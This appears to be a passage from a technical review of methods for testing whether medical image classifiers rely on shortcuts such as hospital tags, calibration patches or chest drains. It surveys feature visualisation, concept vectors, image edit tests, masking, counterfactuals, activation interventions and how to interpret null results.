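Papers from 2025 and 2026 have tried to bring visualisations closer to real images, but have not settled whether this makes them more accurate. Görgün and colleagues compared visualisations of five dog breeds with real photographs in the last layer before the logits. Images from Fourier-based searches clustered together, far from any real photograph, while those from *VITAL* fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed. *VITAL* matches the activations of real images, so this result is close to what it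 optimises. In a study with 58 people, participants also described the class more accurately in their own words when shown *VITAL*'s images than when shown those from earlier methods, which is better evidence that people can interpret the images.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) applies a similar layer-by-layer comparison to attribution methods. It treats similar activations as evidence that the network processes the images similarly, and uses a separate intervention to test what the output depends on. A synthesised X-ray would also need such an intervention, even if its activations resembled those of real X-rays.

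*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) measures how far synthesised medical images of tissue are from real ones. Because of memory limits, one of its measures compares only the network's final features. In InceptionV1, visualisations looked most natural in the final layers, so a comparison there could miss large differences earlier in the network.

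## What have feature searches shown in medical imaging models?

Most of the experiments described so far used photographs, in which anyone can recognise a fork or a school bus. Researchers have applied activation maximisation to medical images since at least 2018, but mainly to learn what a network responds to in general rather than to look for a particular shortcut.

### Artificial lesions in brain scans

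In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) visualised the units of networks trained on brain MRI scans, which to their knowledge no one had done before. One network classified people by sex from three-dimensional scans of 1,854 mostly healthy people. For two others, the researchers drew artificial lesions on about half of 136,080 two-dimensional slices of those scans and trained the networks to tell these slices from the untouched ones. The lesions were blurred circles for one network and sharp-edged squares for the other.

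The artificial lesions are planted features, so the researchers knew what a search should find, unlike with the sex classifier. Each lesion network had only one thing to learn, and both were more than 99% accurate, so a working search should produce circles from one and squares from the other.

The search penalised large values and used random transformations and smoothing filters. In the first of the five convolutional layers, the search produced wavy stripes for all three networks. By the third layer, the square network's pictures included repeated, nearly square rectangles, while one from the circle network looked like a honeycomb. These two networks differed mainly in the lesions they had seen, so the lesions probably caused the difference in the pictures. Pictures from the sex classifier, which was 92% accurate, were blurry and ambiguous.

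This test was easier than finding a hospital tag because the lesion was the only difference between the two classes, whereas a classifier can use the bones as well as a tag. The researchers also judged the pictures themselves, knowing which lesions they had drawn. They showed three randomly chosen channels per layer and did not count how many of each network's 184 channels revealed the lesion, so the study gives no estimate of the search's sensitivity.

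### Cells and tissues that look alike

Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, trained a network on about 28,000 fluorescence images to distinguish two types of white blood cell, which it did with 95% accuracy. Their feature search used the Fourier parameterisation and random transformations, without an image generator. The pictures for early layers showed colours, edges and textures, but beyond the sixth of ten convolutional layers they became hard to interpret and a few similar patterns dominated. The researchers think the deep layers represent the difference between the two cell types, which may not look like anything recognisable, and compare this to drawing the difference between a cat and a dog. The difference between two neighbouring bone-age groups could be just as hard to draw.

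Webb and colleagues worried that the background of an image might reveal the experimental conditions, and through them the cell type. To prevent this shortcut, they deleted pixels dimmer than 20% of the maximum in each colour channel before training. With less strict filtering, accuracy rose to 97–98%. The extra accuracy could have come from faint parts of the cells or from traces of the experiment. A feature search of the less strictly filtered network might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Webb and colleagues don't report one.

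*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* tested whether pathologists could recognise synthesised images of tissue. The researchers trained a prediction layer on top of UNI, a large pretrained pathology network, to sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. They then synthesised images for each class by maximising its logit for 8,192 steps, using the Fourier parameterisation. Four pathologists labelled real and synthesised images. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for real images and 0.31 for synthesised ones. In the synthesised images, they recognised fat, immune cells and tumours fairly consistently but often disagreed about muscle and connective tissue.

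A second network sorted images into 11 types of cancer, and the pictures the search produced for it were harder to read. Pathologists mistook some pictures of breast cancer for kidney cancer and some of kidney cancer for lymphoma. They also agreed less about real images of these cancers, so the search explains only part of the difficulty.

### A generator trained on lung lesions

In *Explaining Clinical Decision Support Systems in Medical Imaging using Cycle-Consistent Activation Maximization*, Katzmann, Taubmann and colleagues (2020) used activation maximisation to explain a classifier's decisions about individual images. The classifier labelled lung lesions in CT scans as benign or malignant, with an AUROC of about 0.80. The team used 772 lesions from the public LIDC collection, took radiologists' ratings as the labels and left out borderline cases.

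The method trains two image generators, G₊ and G₋. Each redraws a real image x, G₊ to raise the predicted probability of malignancy and G₋ to lower it. Three penalties act as the regulariser. They discourage unnecessary changes, images that a second network can distinguish from real ones, and changes that the other generator cannot undo. The explanation is the difference between the two redrawn images:

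R(x) = G₊(x) − G₋(x)

On test images, the average predicted probability was 0.47 before any change, 0.82 after G₊ and 0.29 after G₋, so the changes affect the output. But a generator can change several properties at once, so the result doesn't show which of them affected it.

Eight medical engineers rated the explanations for 24 lesions on a scale from −4 to 4. The new method averaged 1.92 for looking reasonable and 1.76 for making medical sense, while three heat-map methods each averaged below zero. None of the raters took part as clinicians, and the classifier had labelled all 24 lesions correctly. Such ratings also favour explanations that match what people expect. If a classifier relied on a hospital tag, an accurate explanation would highlight the tag, and a rater could reasonably say it made no medical sense. The study couldn't have found a tag in the corner of a scan, because the classifier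 saw only a 45 mm square around each lesion.

### Clinical measurements as concepts

Concept vectors let researchers ask about a property by name. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, adapted them to measurements, such as the size of cell nuclei, that are not simply present or absent. They fit

c(x) = v · h(x) + error

where c(x) is the measurement for image x and v is the concept vector. The fit's R² on new images, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, shows how well a linear formula can recover the measurement.

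Graziani and colleagues first studied a ResNet-101 that detected breast cancer in tissue images with 92% accuracy. In the deepest layer they tested, R² was between 0.60 and 0.70 for the area of the nuclei and three measures of their texture. R² was low and unstable for two other measurements, including how elongated the nuclei were. They concluded that the network had not learned these two and left them out of the rest of the analysis.

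The second network graded an eye disease of premature babies from 4,800 retinal images. It encoded the curvature, twisting and width of blood vessels. Its input was only a black-and-white map of the vessels, so it could not have used text on the original photograph.

A concept's importance score is R² times μ/σ, where μ is the average directional derivative across images and σ is its standard deviation. The scores are then divided by the one that is largest in absolute value. Dividing by σ and by the largest score makes it hard to tell whether an effect is too small to matter. A derivative averaging 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives μ/σ = 10, while one averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives only 2, although its average effect is 100 times as large. The highest-ranked concept always scores 1 or −1, even if every effect is tiny.

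A low TCAV score can also mislead by making a network appear to ignore a property that lowers its output. For one texture measure, the breast cancer network had a TCAV score of 0.01, meaning that raising the measure increased the cancer score in only 1% of images. Raising it consistently lowered the cancer score, so the same measure had the strongest effect of all on Graziani and colleagues' scale, at −1.

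Graziani and colleagues suggest using their method before deployment to check whether watermarks and text annotations affect a network's decisions. Such a check would cover the hospital tag, but they did not run one.

### Rulers, dark corners and chest tubes

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) tested for specific unwanted properties. The first network was a ResNet-50 that distinguished melanomas from benign skin lesions with an AUROC of 0.91. Nicolson labelled images for three possible shortcuts: a ruler, dark corners and dark borders. He made 30 concept vectors for each, using 70 example images per concept.

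The result for the ruler was inconclusive. In one layer, the TCAV scores suggested that a ruler made a melanoma diagnosis more likely, and in a later layer, less likely. The vectors detected rulers about equally well in both layers, so there was no good reason to trust one layer's score over the other's. There was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners.

At first, many of the scores for the three shortcuts were not statistically significant. Nicolson then noticed that the vectors for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the image, so he retrained the vectors on randomly flipped examples. The new vectors were more accurate, and the scores were significant in more layers, although the network had not changed. A developer who had stopped after the first attempt could have reported little sign of these shortcuts.

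The vectors for medical concepts had a more basic problem. Those for regular and irregular blood vessels should have pointed in different directions, but they were more similar to each other than to the vectors for any other concept. Nicolson suspects they were similar because they shared comparison images, and concludes that their TCAV scores cannot be interpreted.

In his chest X-ray experiment, he trained two ResNet-50 networks to detect conditions including atelectasis (a collapsed lung). He created a known shortcut in one network's training data by removing every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that devices helped predict atelectasis. He then used TextCAVs to rank 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by how much each network's atelectasis logit responded to them.

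| | Standard network | Biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 sentences that mention support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Top 50 sentences related to atelectasis | 28 | 2 |
| AUROC for atelectasis, standard test images | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| AUROC for atelectasis, biased test images | not reported | 0.81 |

The ranking clearly separated the two networks, whereas a test on biased images alone would have given the biased network a better score than the standard network's. But the top sentence for the standard network was also about a tube. That network may use tubes to some extent, since the original data also contain patients with both atelectasis and a tube, or the ranking may be noisy. An auditor with only one network would have to decide whether 13 sentences out of 50 is too many, and two networks are too few to set a threshold. The association between atelectasis and devices was also as strong as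 possible, because every atelectasis patient in the biased training set had a device.

### Sparse autoencoders

In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied sparse autoencoders or related methods to medical models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of large pretrained imaging networks and used a language model to describe the features. Ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the networks' performance on later tasks. Having so few makes the main features quicker to inspect, but a shortcut that affects few patients could easily fall outside the top ten.

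*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses activation maximisation to draw autoencoder features. It uses the Fourier parameterisation and penalises bright pixels to keep the background dark. This suits images of neurons, but on an X-ray the same penalty would make the search less likely to draw a bright tag in an empty corner. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to a model that handles both text and images. *CXR-LanIC* (2025) presents an interpretable chest X-ray classifier grounded in language.

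### What the studies tested for

The main studies differ in whether they tested an unwanted property by name and what failures they reported.

| Study | Unwanted property tested by name | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|
| Eitel and colleagues | None | Ambiguous pictures for sex; no count of missed lesions |
| Webb and colleagues | None (background removed before training) | Pictures hard to interpret beyond the sixth layer |
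| *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases* | None | Pathologists misread or disagreed about pictures |
| Katzmann and colleagues | None | No count of missed features |
| Graziani and colleagues | None (watermarks and text suggested) | Two measurements not recovered reliably |
| Nicolson, skin lesions | Ruler, dark corners, dark borders | Contradictory results for the ruler |
| Nicolson, chest X-rays | Support devices | Unrelated sentences among the top results |

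None of these studies claimed that a network did not use an unwanted property. Graziani and colleagues came closest when they stated that their network had not learned two measurements, but these were ordinary features of cell nuclei, and the statement was about whether the network encoded them, not whether it used them. None of the studies tested its method on a set of networks known to use a shortcut to measure how often the method would miss it. The best evidence on the tag itself is still Adebayo and colleagues' TCAV experiment on hand X-rays.

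### Why medical images are harder to search

Smoothing penalties remove fine texture first. A search for a school bus can lose a lot of this texture and still produce a useful picture, because a bus is recognisable from its outline. In medical images, the texture may matter more. Texture measures had the strongest effects in Graziani and colleagues' breast cancer network. One of the filters that Eitel and colleagues tried smoothed their pictures too much, possibly because brain scans have a dark background.

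Feature searches take more work when the scans are three-dimensional. Each scan given to Eitel and colleagues' sex classifier contained about 7.2 million values, roughly 48 times as many as a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. They found it easy to extend the search to three dimensions, but with one picture for each of the network's 184 channels and 182 slices per picture, someone would have to look at about 33,500 slices. At ten seconds each, that would take 93 hours, even for this very small network.

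Medical datasets also tend to be small. Eitel and colleagues suspect that their sex classifier needed more scans, which might explain its blurry pictures. But it also had a harder task than the lesion networks and was the only one that used three-dimensional scans, so we can't tell from the study which of these differences made the pictures blurry.

Small datasets also make it harder to train an image generator that keeps the search's images realistic. Generators trained on photographs of things like animals and furniture are little help in producing lung images, so Katzmann and colleagues trained their own on the same kind of images as the classifier.

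Finally, a specialist may have to interpret the pictures. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that tried activation maximisation on both photographs and medical images, found fingers in the pictures for "hammer" and fences in those for "llama", which anyone can see are not part of the object. The thesis reports that common sense does not help in the same way with medical images, and that the method was difficult to use on them. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, likewise leave an interactive session with a radiologist to future work. A hospital tag is easier to identify than most shortcuts, because anyone can recognise lettering. The type of scanner may be much harder, since even a radiologist might not know which faint pattern in a synthesised image indicates it.

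## How is reliance tested by changing the image or the network?

Someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can test this without a feature search, by pasting the tag onto an X-ray and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes. This is called an edit test. It measures reliance directly if the edit changes only the tag, but such an edit can be hard to make.

### An edit test for the hospital tag

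The tester takes, say, 1,000 untagged X-rays like those the classifier will see in use, copies each one, and pastes the tag into a corner of the copy, clear of the hand. The frozen classifier scores both versions, and the tester records the difference in the probability of pre-puberty for each pair. The results should include the average difference (R in the definition of reliance), the share of X-rays whose predicted age group changes, and both figures for the subgroup of children with the worst result. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 children are close to the boundary of pre-puberty, and the tag changes the answer for 20 of them and for nobody else. The share of changed answers is then 2% overall but 20% among the borderline children. The tester should choose the subgroups in advance and avoid very small ones, because two changed answers in a group of ten also make 20%.

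Pasting anything into an image can affect a classifier, so the test needs a control. The tester makes another copy of each X-ray with an irrelevant edit of the same size in the same place, such as the tag with its pixels shuffled. If the tag changes 20% of borderline answers and the shuffled version changes 18%, the classifier is reacting to bright objects in the corner, regardless of their text. That is still a fault, but it is different from having learned that "MGH" means pre-puberty.

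The tester should also do the reverse and erase tags from X-rays that have them. Varying the tag's typeface, brightness and corner across X-rays makes the result apply to more than one version of the tag. Adebayo and colleagues used a simpler test of this kind, the spurious score, which edits images in only one direction and gives a single summary figure.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

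In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) ran the test in both directions on a skin cancer classifier. Of the images they retrieved from the public ISIC collection, 46% of the 19,298 benign ones contained a coloured calibration patch, but none of the 2,506 malignant ones did.

To remove patches, they used an inpainting network, which fills a masked area with pixels that fit the surroundings. They trained it only on images without patches so that it would learn to draw skin. Some masks left a rim of the patch visible, which the network might have used to redraw the patch, so they enlarged the masks. To add patches, they cut them out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones, then discarded the images in which the patch covered part of the lesion, leaving 361 of 492 images.

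They also made a second classifier by replacing every patch in the training images with inpainted skin and retraining.

| | Patch removed from benign images | Patch added to malignant images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier: average change in probability | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Standard classifier: decisions changed | 21.1% | 69.5% |
| Retrained classifier: average change in probability | 0.04 | 0.21 |
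| Retrained classifier: decisions changed | 0.6% | 33.5% |

Adding patches reduced the share of cancers that the standard classifier caught from 88.6% to 19.1%. Testing only the removal of patches would have made the problem look much milder, since the classifier still got 78.8% of the benign lesions right without them.

In the first of two controls, the researchers inpainted random areas of images that had no patch, and the share of cancers caught fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%. Many of the largest changes came from images where the inpainting covered part of the lesion. In the second control, they inpainted the exact area each added patch had covered. This did not produce the large drops seen with the patches, so the patches themselves had caused those drops, rather than the loss of what was underneath.

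The retrained classifier had never seen a patch, so it can't have learned that patches mean "benign", yet adding one changed a third of its decisions. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the patches were so unfamiliar that they made its output unreliable. The classifier still relies on the patch in the sense that adding one changes its output, and a cancer missed for this reason is just as harmful to the patient. But the remedy may be different, because training the classifier on images with patches beside both kinds of lesion might work better than hiding all the patches.

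The study also shows why editing images is better than comparing images that happen to have a property with images that don't. The standard classifier correctly classified 99.9% of benign lesions with a patch and 53.7% of those without, a gap of 46 percentage points. Removing the patches lowered accuracy by only 21 points. Part of the gap therefore seems to have another cause, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may appear more often beside obviously benign lesions.

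### Hiding whole regions

Pasting and erasing require the tester to name the property. Masking can catch properties that nobody has thought of, by hiding everything outside the relevant part of the body or everything inside it.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect five conditions in 93,203 chest X-rays. They trained one version on full images and the others on images with the lungs removed or images of the lungs alone. The mask either followed the outline of the lungs or was a simple box.

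Classifiers trained on images without lungs could still predict the diagnosis from the rest of the image. Even with the whole box around the lungs blacked out, the AUROC for pneumonia was 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple formula that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. To test whether the ordinary classifier, trained on full images, also uses this information, the researchers gave it masked images. For all five conditions, it did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

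Some medically relevant information remained, because the heart is still visible when only the lungs are missing, and fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the mask. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to read some of the images. The resident found two of the 35 conditions present in images without lungs. The resident also had trouble with some full images, but the result suggests that the classifier was mostly using things a radiologist wouldn't look for.

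Masking has side effects. A mask that follows the lungs leaves their outline visible. It also adds large black areas, which a classifier trained on full images has never seen, and this may partly explain its poor results on lungs alone.

A shortcut inside the region also remains when everything outside it is masked. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of the eye, in which doctors diagnose glaucoma mainly from the optic disc. Classifiers trained without the disc did little better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.58 or less), and one trained on the disc alone reached 0.78. Those scores didn't reveal a shortcut. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUROC rose to 1.0. The classifier was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which on its own isn't a sign of glaucoma. In the tag example, masking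 everything outside the hand would expose reliance on a tag in the corner but not on a marker lying across the wrist.

### Letting a search choose the edit

A counterfactual image is a real image changed as little as possible to get a different answer from the classifier. Making one resembles activation maximisation, except that the search starts from a patient's X-ray and the penalty keeps the result close to that X-ray.

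Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022), in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, call their version TraCE. It uses an autoencoder that compresses each chest X-ray into a list z of 100 numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. The search looks for a new list:

z* = argmin over z′ of [ η₁ ‖z − z′‖² + η₂ L(z′) + η₃ δ(z′) ]

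The first term penalises distance from the original X-ray. L is large when the prediction misses the desired answer, and δ is the width of the classifier's margin of error, so the search avoids images with uncertain predictions. The constants η₁, η₂ and η₃ set the weights of the terms.

To test whether TraCE could expose a shortcut, the researchers printed the word PNEUMONIA in the top-left corner of every abnormal X-ray and trained the autoencoder and the classifier on the altered collection. They then searched for versions of normal X-rays that the classifier would label abnormal, and for versions of abnormal X-rays that it would label normal, without specifying which part of the image to change. In the examples they show, the normal-to-abnormal search changed only the top-left corner. The abnormal-to-normal search mainly removed the word.

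This was an easy case, since the word identified abnormal images perfectly and the autoencoder had learned to reproduce it. The researchers showed individual X-rays but did not count how often the method succeeds across many classifiers. Their classifier takes the 100 numbers as input instead of the pixels. To use TraCE on an ordinary bone-age classifier, an auditor would have to put an autoencoder in front of it, and the autoencoder might discard something as small as a tag.

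The researchers also applied TraCE to a classifier trained on the original X-rays. The changes were concentrated in the chest, so the researchers concluded that the classifier had not learned shortcuts such as scanner-specific features. This doesn't follow, because the search favours the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. If clouding the lungs is a smaller change than adding a tag, the counterfactual image will show cloudy lungs, even if adding the tag would also have altered the answer.

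### COVID-19 detectors and the second hospital

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The usual training data combined positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with negative ones from a single US hospital, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis.

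Heat maps often highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. To test whether the classifier relied on these markers, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, four of these swaps raised the negative image's score by more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. The classifier's COVID-19 score also rose when the researchers moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the positive X-rays.

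The control is good, and it shows that the marker had an exceptional effect compared with other patches in the same two images. It doesn't measure the marker's average effect over many patients.

The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The loss persisted with simpler networks and when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so shortcuts were the most likely explanation. Some of the remaining performance could also have come from shortcuts that worked in both collections. Positive and negative X-rays differed in patient positioning in Spain too, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease.

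An external test therefore can't expose a shortcut that both hospitals share, such as similar-looking tags on the X-rays of younger patients. Erasing the tags would expose it at either hospital. Even when an external test does show a drop, it doesn't reveal which property was responsible.

Checking the data can suggest which edits to try. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut in collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A classifier trained on COVIDx could therefore use sharpness or contrast as a shortcut, and a tester can find out whether it does by blurring images or changing their contrast.

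### Chest drains, scanners and other things that are hard to paste in

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier that recognises the drain does best on patients who have already been diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a classifier that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that excluding images with drains also lowered performance in two large public collections.

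These comparisons are between different patients, like the one between lesions with and without patches, and could exaggerate the effect in the same way. Patients with drains may have larger collapses that are easier to see.

One improvement is to balance the test set. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* trains on data in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, then tests on equal numbers of images from the four combinations of drain and collapsed lung. Drains are then equally common in test images with and without a collapsed lung, so a classifier that responded only to drains would have an AUROC of 0.5. Balancing the test set requires knowing which images contain drains. For one of its two collections, the study had to find them with a second classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test of 60 images. The researchers kept only its most confident predictions.

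Matching extends this idea to many properties at once. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network on hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The same kind of network could identify the scanner model from the image with an AUROC of 1.00. To find out how much such information helped the network detect fractures, they built several test sets. Each contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about as many without, but the X-rays without fractures resembled the fracture cases more closely in each successive set.

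| What the two groups had in common | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chosen at random) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All recorded patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient variables and hospital variables, including the scanner | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the network did no better than chance. This is strong evidence that its score without matching came from these variables or from things correlated with them, but it doesn't show that the scanner in particular was responsible. Cajas and colleagues miscite the study as showing that scanner identity predicted fractures perfectly, when the perfect score was for recognising the scanner.

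Badgeley and colleagues also tested another group's fracture detector, whose AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching. However, they had fewer variables to match on for that detector, and matching can only rule out reliance on recorded variables.

### Shortcut testing for age and race

Age is hard to edit because it affects the whole image, and reliance on it is hard to judge because it may be medically relevant. Thiagarajan and colleagues used TraCE to change 500 normal X-rays so that each moved towards "abnormal". When they also made the patient look 70, the probability of "abnormal" rose by a further 0.09 on average. Making female patients look male had no apparent effect. But making a patient look decades older may alter the bones, heart and lungs together, so it isn't clear which of these the classifier responded to.

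Brown and colleagues changed the training instead of the image. Their method, shortcut testing, gives the classifier a second prediction layer that estimates age from the same activations. During training, the error signal from this layer is multiplied by a constant before it passes back into the backbone. A positive constant makes the backbone encode age more strongly, and a negative one more weakly. They trained 125 classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using 25 constants with five random starts each.

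The researchers then measured how well a probe could read age from each classifier's activations and how much the classifier's error rates varied with age (its unfairness). If classifiers that encode age less are also fairer, the encoding is probably causing some of the unfairness. A negative correlation between the probe's error and the unfairness therefore indicates a shortcut. The correlation was −0.67 when the researchers had strengthened the link between age and disease in the training data, −0.22 with the original data, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when they had balanced the ages. They also found a shortcut involving race in classifiers for an enlarged heart.

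In the data for a skin classifier, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the classifier's performance on acne varied by up to 53% per decade of age. The correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut did not seem to be the cause. But they counted a similar correlation, −0.22, as a shortcut in the chest X-rays, so the acne result is better read as inconclusive.

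Shortcut testing shows whether a way of training tends to produce a shortcut, but the researchers say it does not measure how strong the shortcut is. It requires the training data and many rounds of training, so a regulator who receives only a finished classifier could not run it. It also tests for effects on fairness, so it could miss a classifier that uses age in a way that leaves error rates equal.

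### Removing a direction inside the network

A tester with access to the network can leave the image alone and change the activations. If v is a concept vector of length 1 for the tag, the tester can remove that direction from the activations h:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

The remaining layers then compute an answer from h′. In the network with two activations, where the logits used only their sum, v is (1, −1)/√2. Activations of (3, 1) become (2, 2). The sum is still 4, so the test correctly indicates that the classifier doesn't use the tag.

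The test can wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on a property, or wrongly suggest that it doesn't. The mixed vector (1, 0) was fitted to tagged examples that all showed young bones. Removing it turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), and the sum drops from 4 to 1. The tester would then attribute an effect of the bones to the tag. Information about the property may also survive the removal, as information about the patient's sex did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The answer might then stay the same because the classifier is still using what is left.

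The choice of layer matters too. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* describes experiments in which probes of earlier layers detected noise spread across the image, but only probes of later layers detected a small red square. A tester may therefore need to use different layers for the scanner type and the tag.

### Parasite features

Instead of removing a direction, the tester can give it the value it has for another image:

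h′ = h_base + [ v · (h_source − h_base) ] v

If h_source comes from a tagged X-ray and the answer for the base X-ray changes to pre-puberty, this doesn't prove that the classifier uses the tag. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion can be wrong even when the test works perfectly.

Their argument starts from a unit that responds to a property but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the answer. Suppose h₁ is such a unit, with a value of 1 for tagged X-rays and −1 for untagged ones, while h₂ responds to the bones and determines the answer, with positive values meaning pre-puberty. An untagged X-ray of an older hand gives (−1, −0.5). Adding a tag changes the activations to (1, −0.5) but doesn't change the answer. Suppose the tester then uses the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two sets of activations is (2,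 0), so the formula adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 0.5). This makes h₂ positive and changes the answer to pre-puberty, but only because the tester chose a direction that includes h₂, which the tag does not affect.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines one direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that changes the output, although the network never links the two. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a method that can stretch as well as rotate the activations can always find such a combination. Methods that can only rotate the activations can also find one, but under stricter conditions.

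They then found parasite features in real language models. In one experiment, they looked for a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. They found a direction through which changing the subject's gender changed the verb from singular to plural. In the second, they looked for a more plausible step, carrying the one when adding two-digit numbers, and found a direction that controlled the result. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model could evidently add without them. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues caution that networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that a part is unused.

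They did not test image classifiers, but their argument is about lists of activations, so it applies to any network that has them. They suspect that probes and sparse autoencoders could produce the same illusion. For the tag, one can check for the illusion by editing the image. In the example above, pasting a real tag onto the X-ray changes h₁ but does not change h₂ or the answer. This check is much harder for the type of scanner.

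Internal tests also need controls in which there is nothing to find. Cajas and colleagues ran their toolkit on artificial activations that contained no shortcut, and three of its 13 methods reported one every time. On real chest X-rays, between six and eight of the 13 methods flagged the patient's sex, depending on the network. Without the three that failed the control, between three and five of the remaining ten did.

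## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing?

Suppose an analyst searches the bone-age classifier and none of the resulting pictures shows a tag. This is a null result, meaning that a search or test found no sign of the property. The classifier may ignore the tag, as the developer hopes, or it may use the tag and the search missed this. How strongly the null result supports the first explanation depends on how likely the search was to miss a tag that the classifier does use.

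### Five explanations for a null result

| Explanation | Check that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| The classifier doesn't use the tag | An edit test in which the tag changes the classifier's answers |
| The analyst searched the wrong units | Pasting tags onto real X-rays and confirming that the search covered every unit that responds |
| The search stopped at a local maximum | Pasting a tag into the finished picture and confirming that the objective, a − R, doesn't rise |
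| The regulariser suppressed the tag | Pasting a tag into the finished picture and confirming that the activation, a, doesn't rise |
| The viewer didn't recognise the tag | Mixing in pictures from classifiers known to use the tag and confirming that the viewer spots them |

Pasting a tag into the finished picture can show whether the search left it out because it stopped at a local maximum or because the regulariser's penalty outweighed the gain in activation. In the earlier example, adding a tag raised the pre-puberty logit from 40 to 42 and the penalty by 3. The objective fell by 1, so the regulariser kept the tag out. If the penalty had risen by only 1, the objective would have risen by 1, which would show that the search had missed a better image. If the activation doesn't change, the unit probably doesn't respond to the tag, at least against that background. The analyst should try several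 positions and sizes, and repeat the check on real X-rays, because a synthesised image can activate the network in unusual ways.

If the property is a tag, the analyst can paste it into images and run an edit test. Most checks of this kind are unavailable for scanner type, so the analyst has to measure how often the whole search misses that property in classifiers known to use it.

Such failures can be common even if each step of the search usually works. The search has to reach the right unit, avoid poor local maxima, produce the tag despite the regulariser, and make it recognisable to the viewer. If each of these four steps succeeds 84% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole search succeeds only about half the time. For a sensitivity of 0.95, each step has to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

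Searching only part of the network further lowers the chance of finding a feature. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for features linked to the sentiment of film reviews in a small language model. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features and acknowledges that this may miss rare but important ones. A feature for a tag that appears on 1% of X-rays would have low average activity, so a similar selection could easily leave it out.

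### How far a null result lowers the probability

Let π be the probability, before the search, that the classifier relies on the tag. Let s be the search's sensitivity and α its false alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a null result:

P(relies | null result) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

If the prior π is 0.2, then 200 of 1,000 classifiers rely on the tag and 800 don't. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, the search finds nothing for 100 of the 200 and 720 of the 800. Of these 820 null results, 100 are for classifiers that rely on the tag, so a null result lowers the probability of reliance only from 0.2 to about 0.12. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the search misses only 10 of the 200, and the probability falls to 10/730, or about 0.014.

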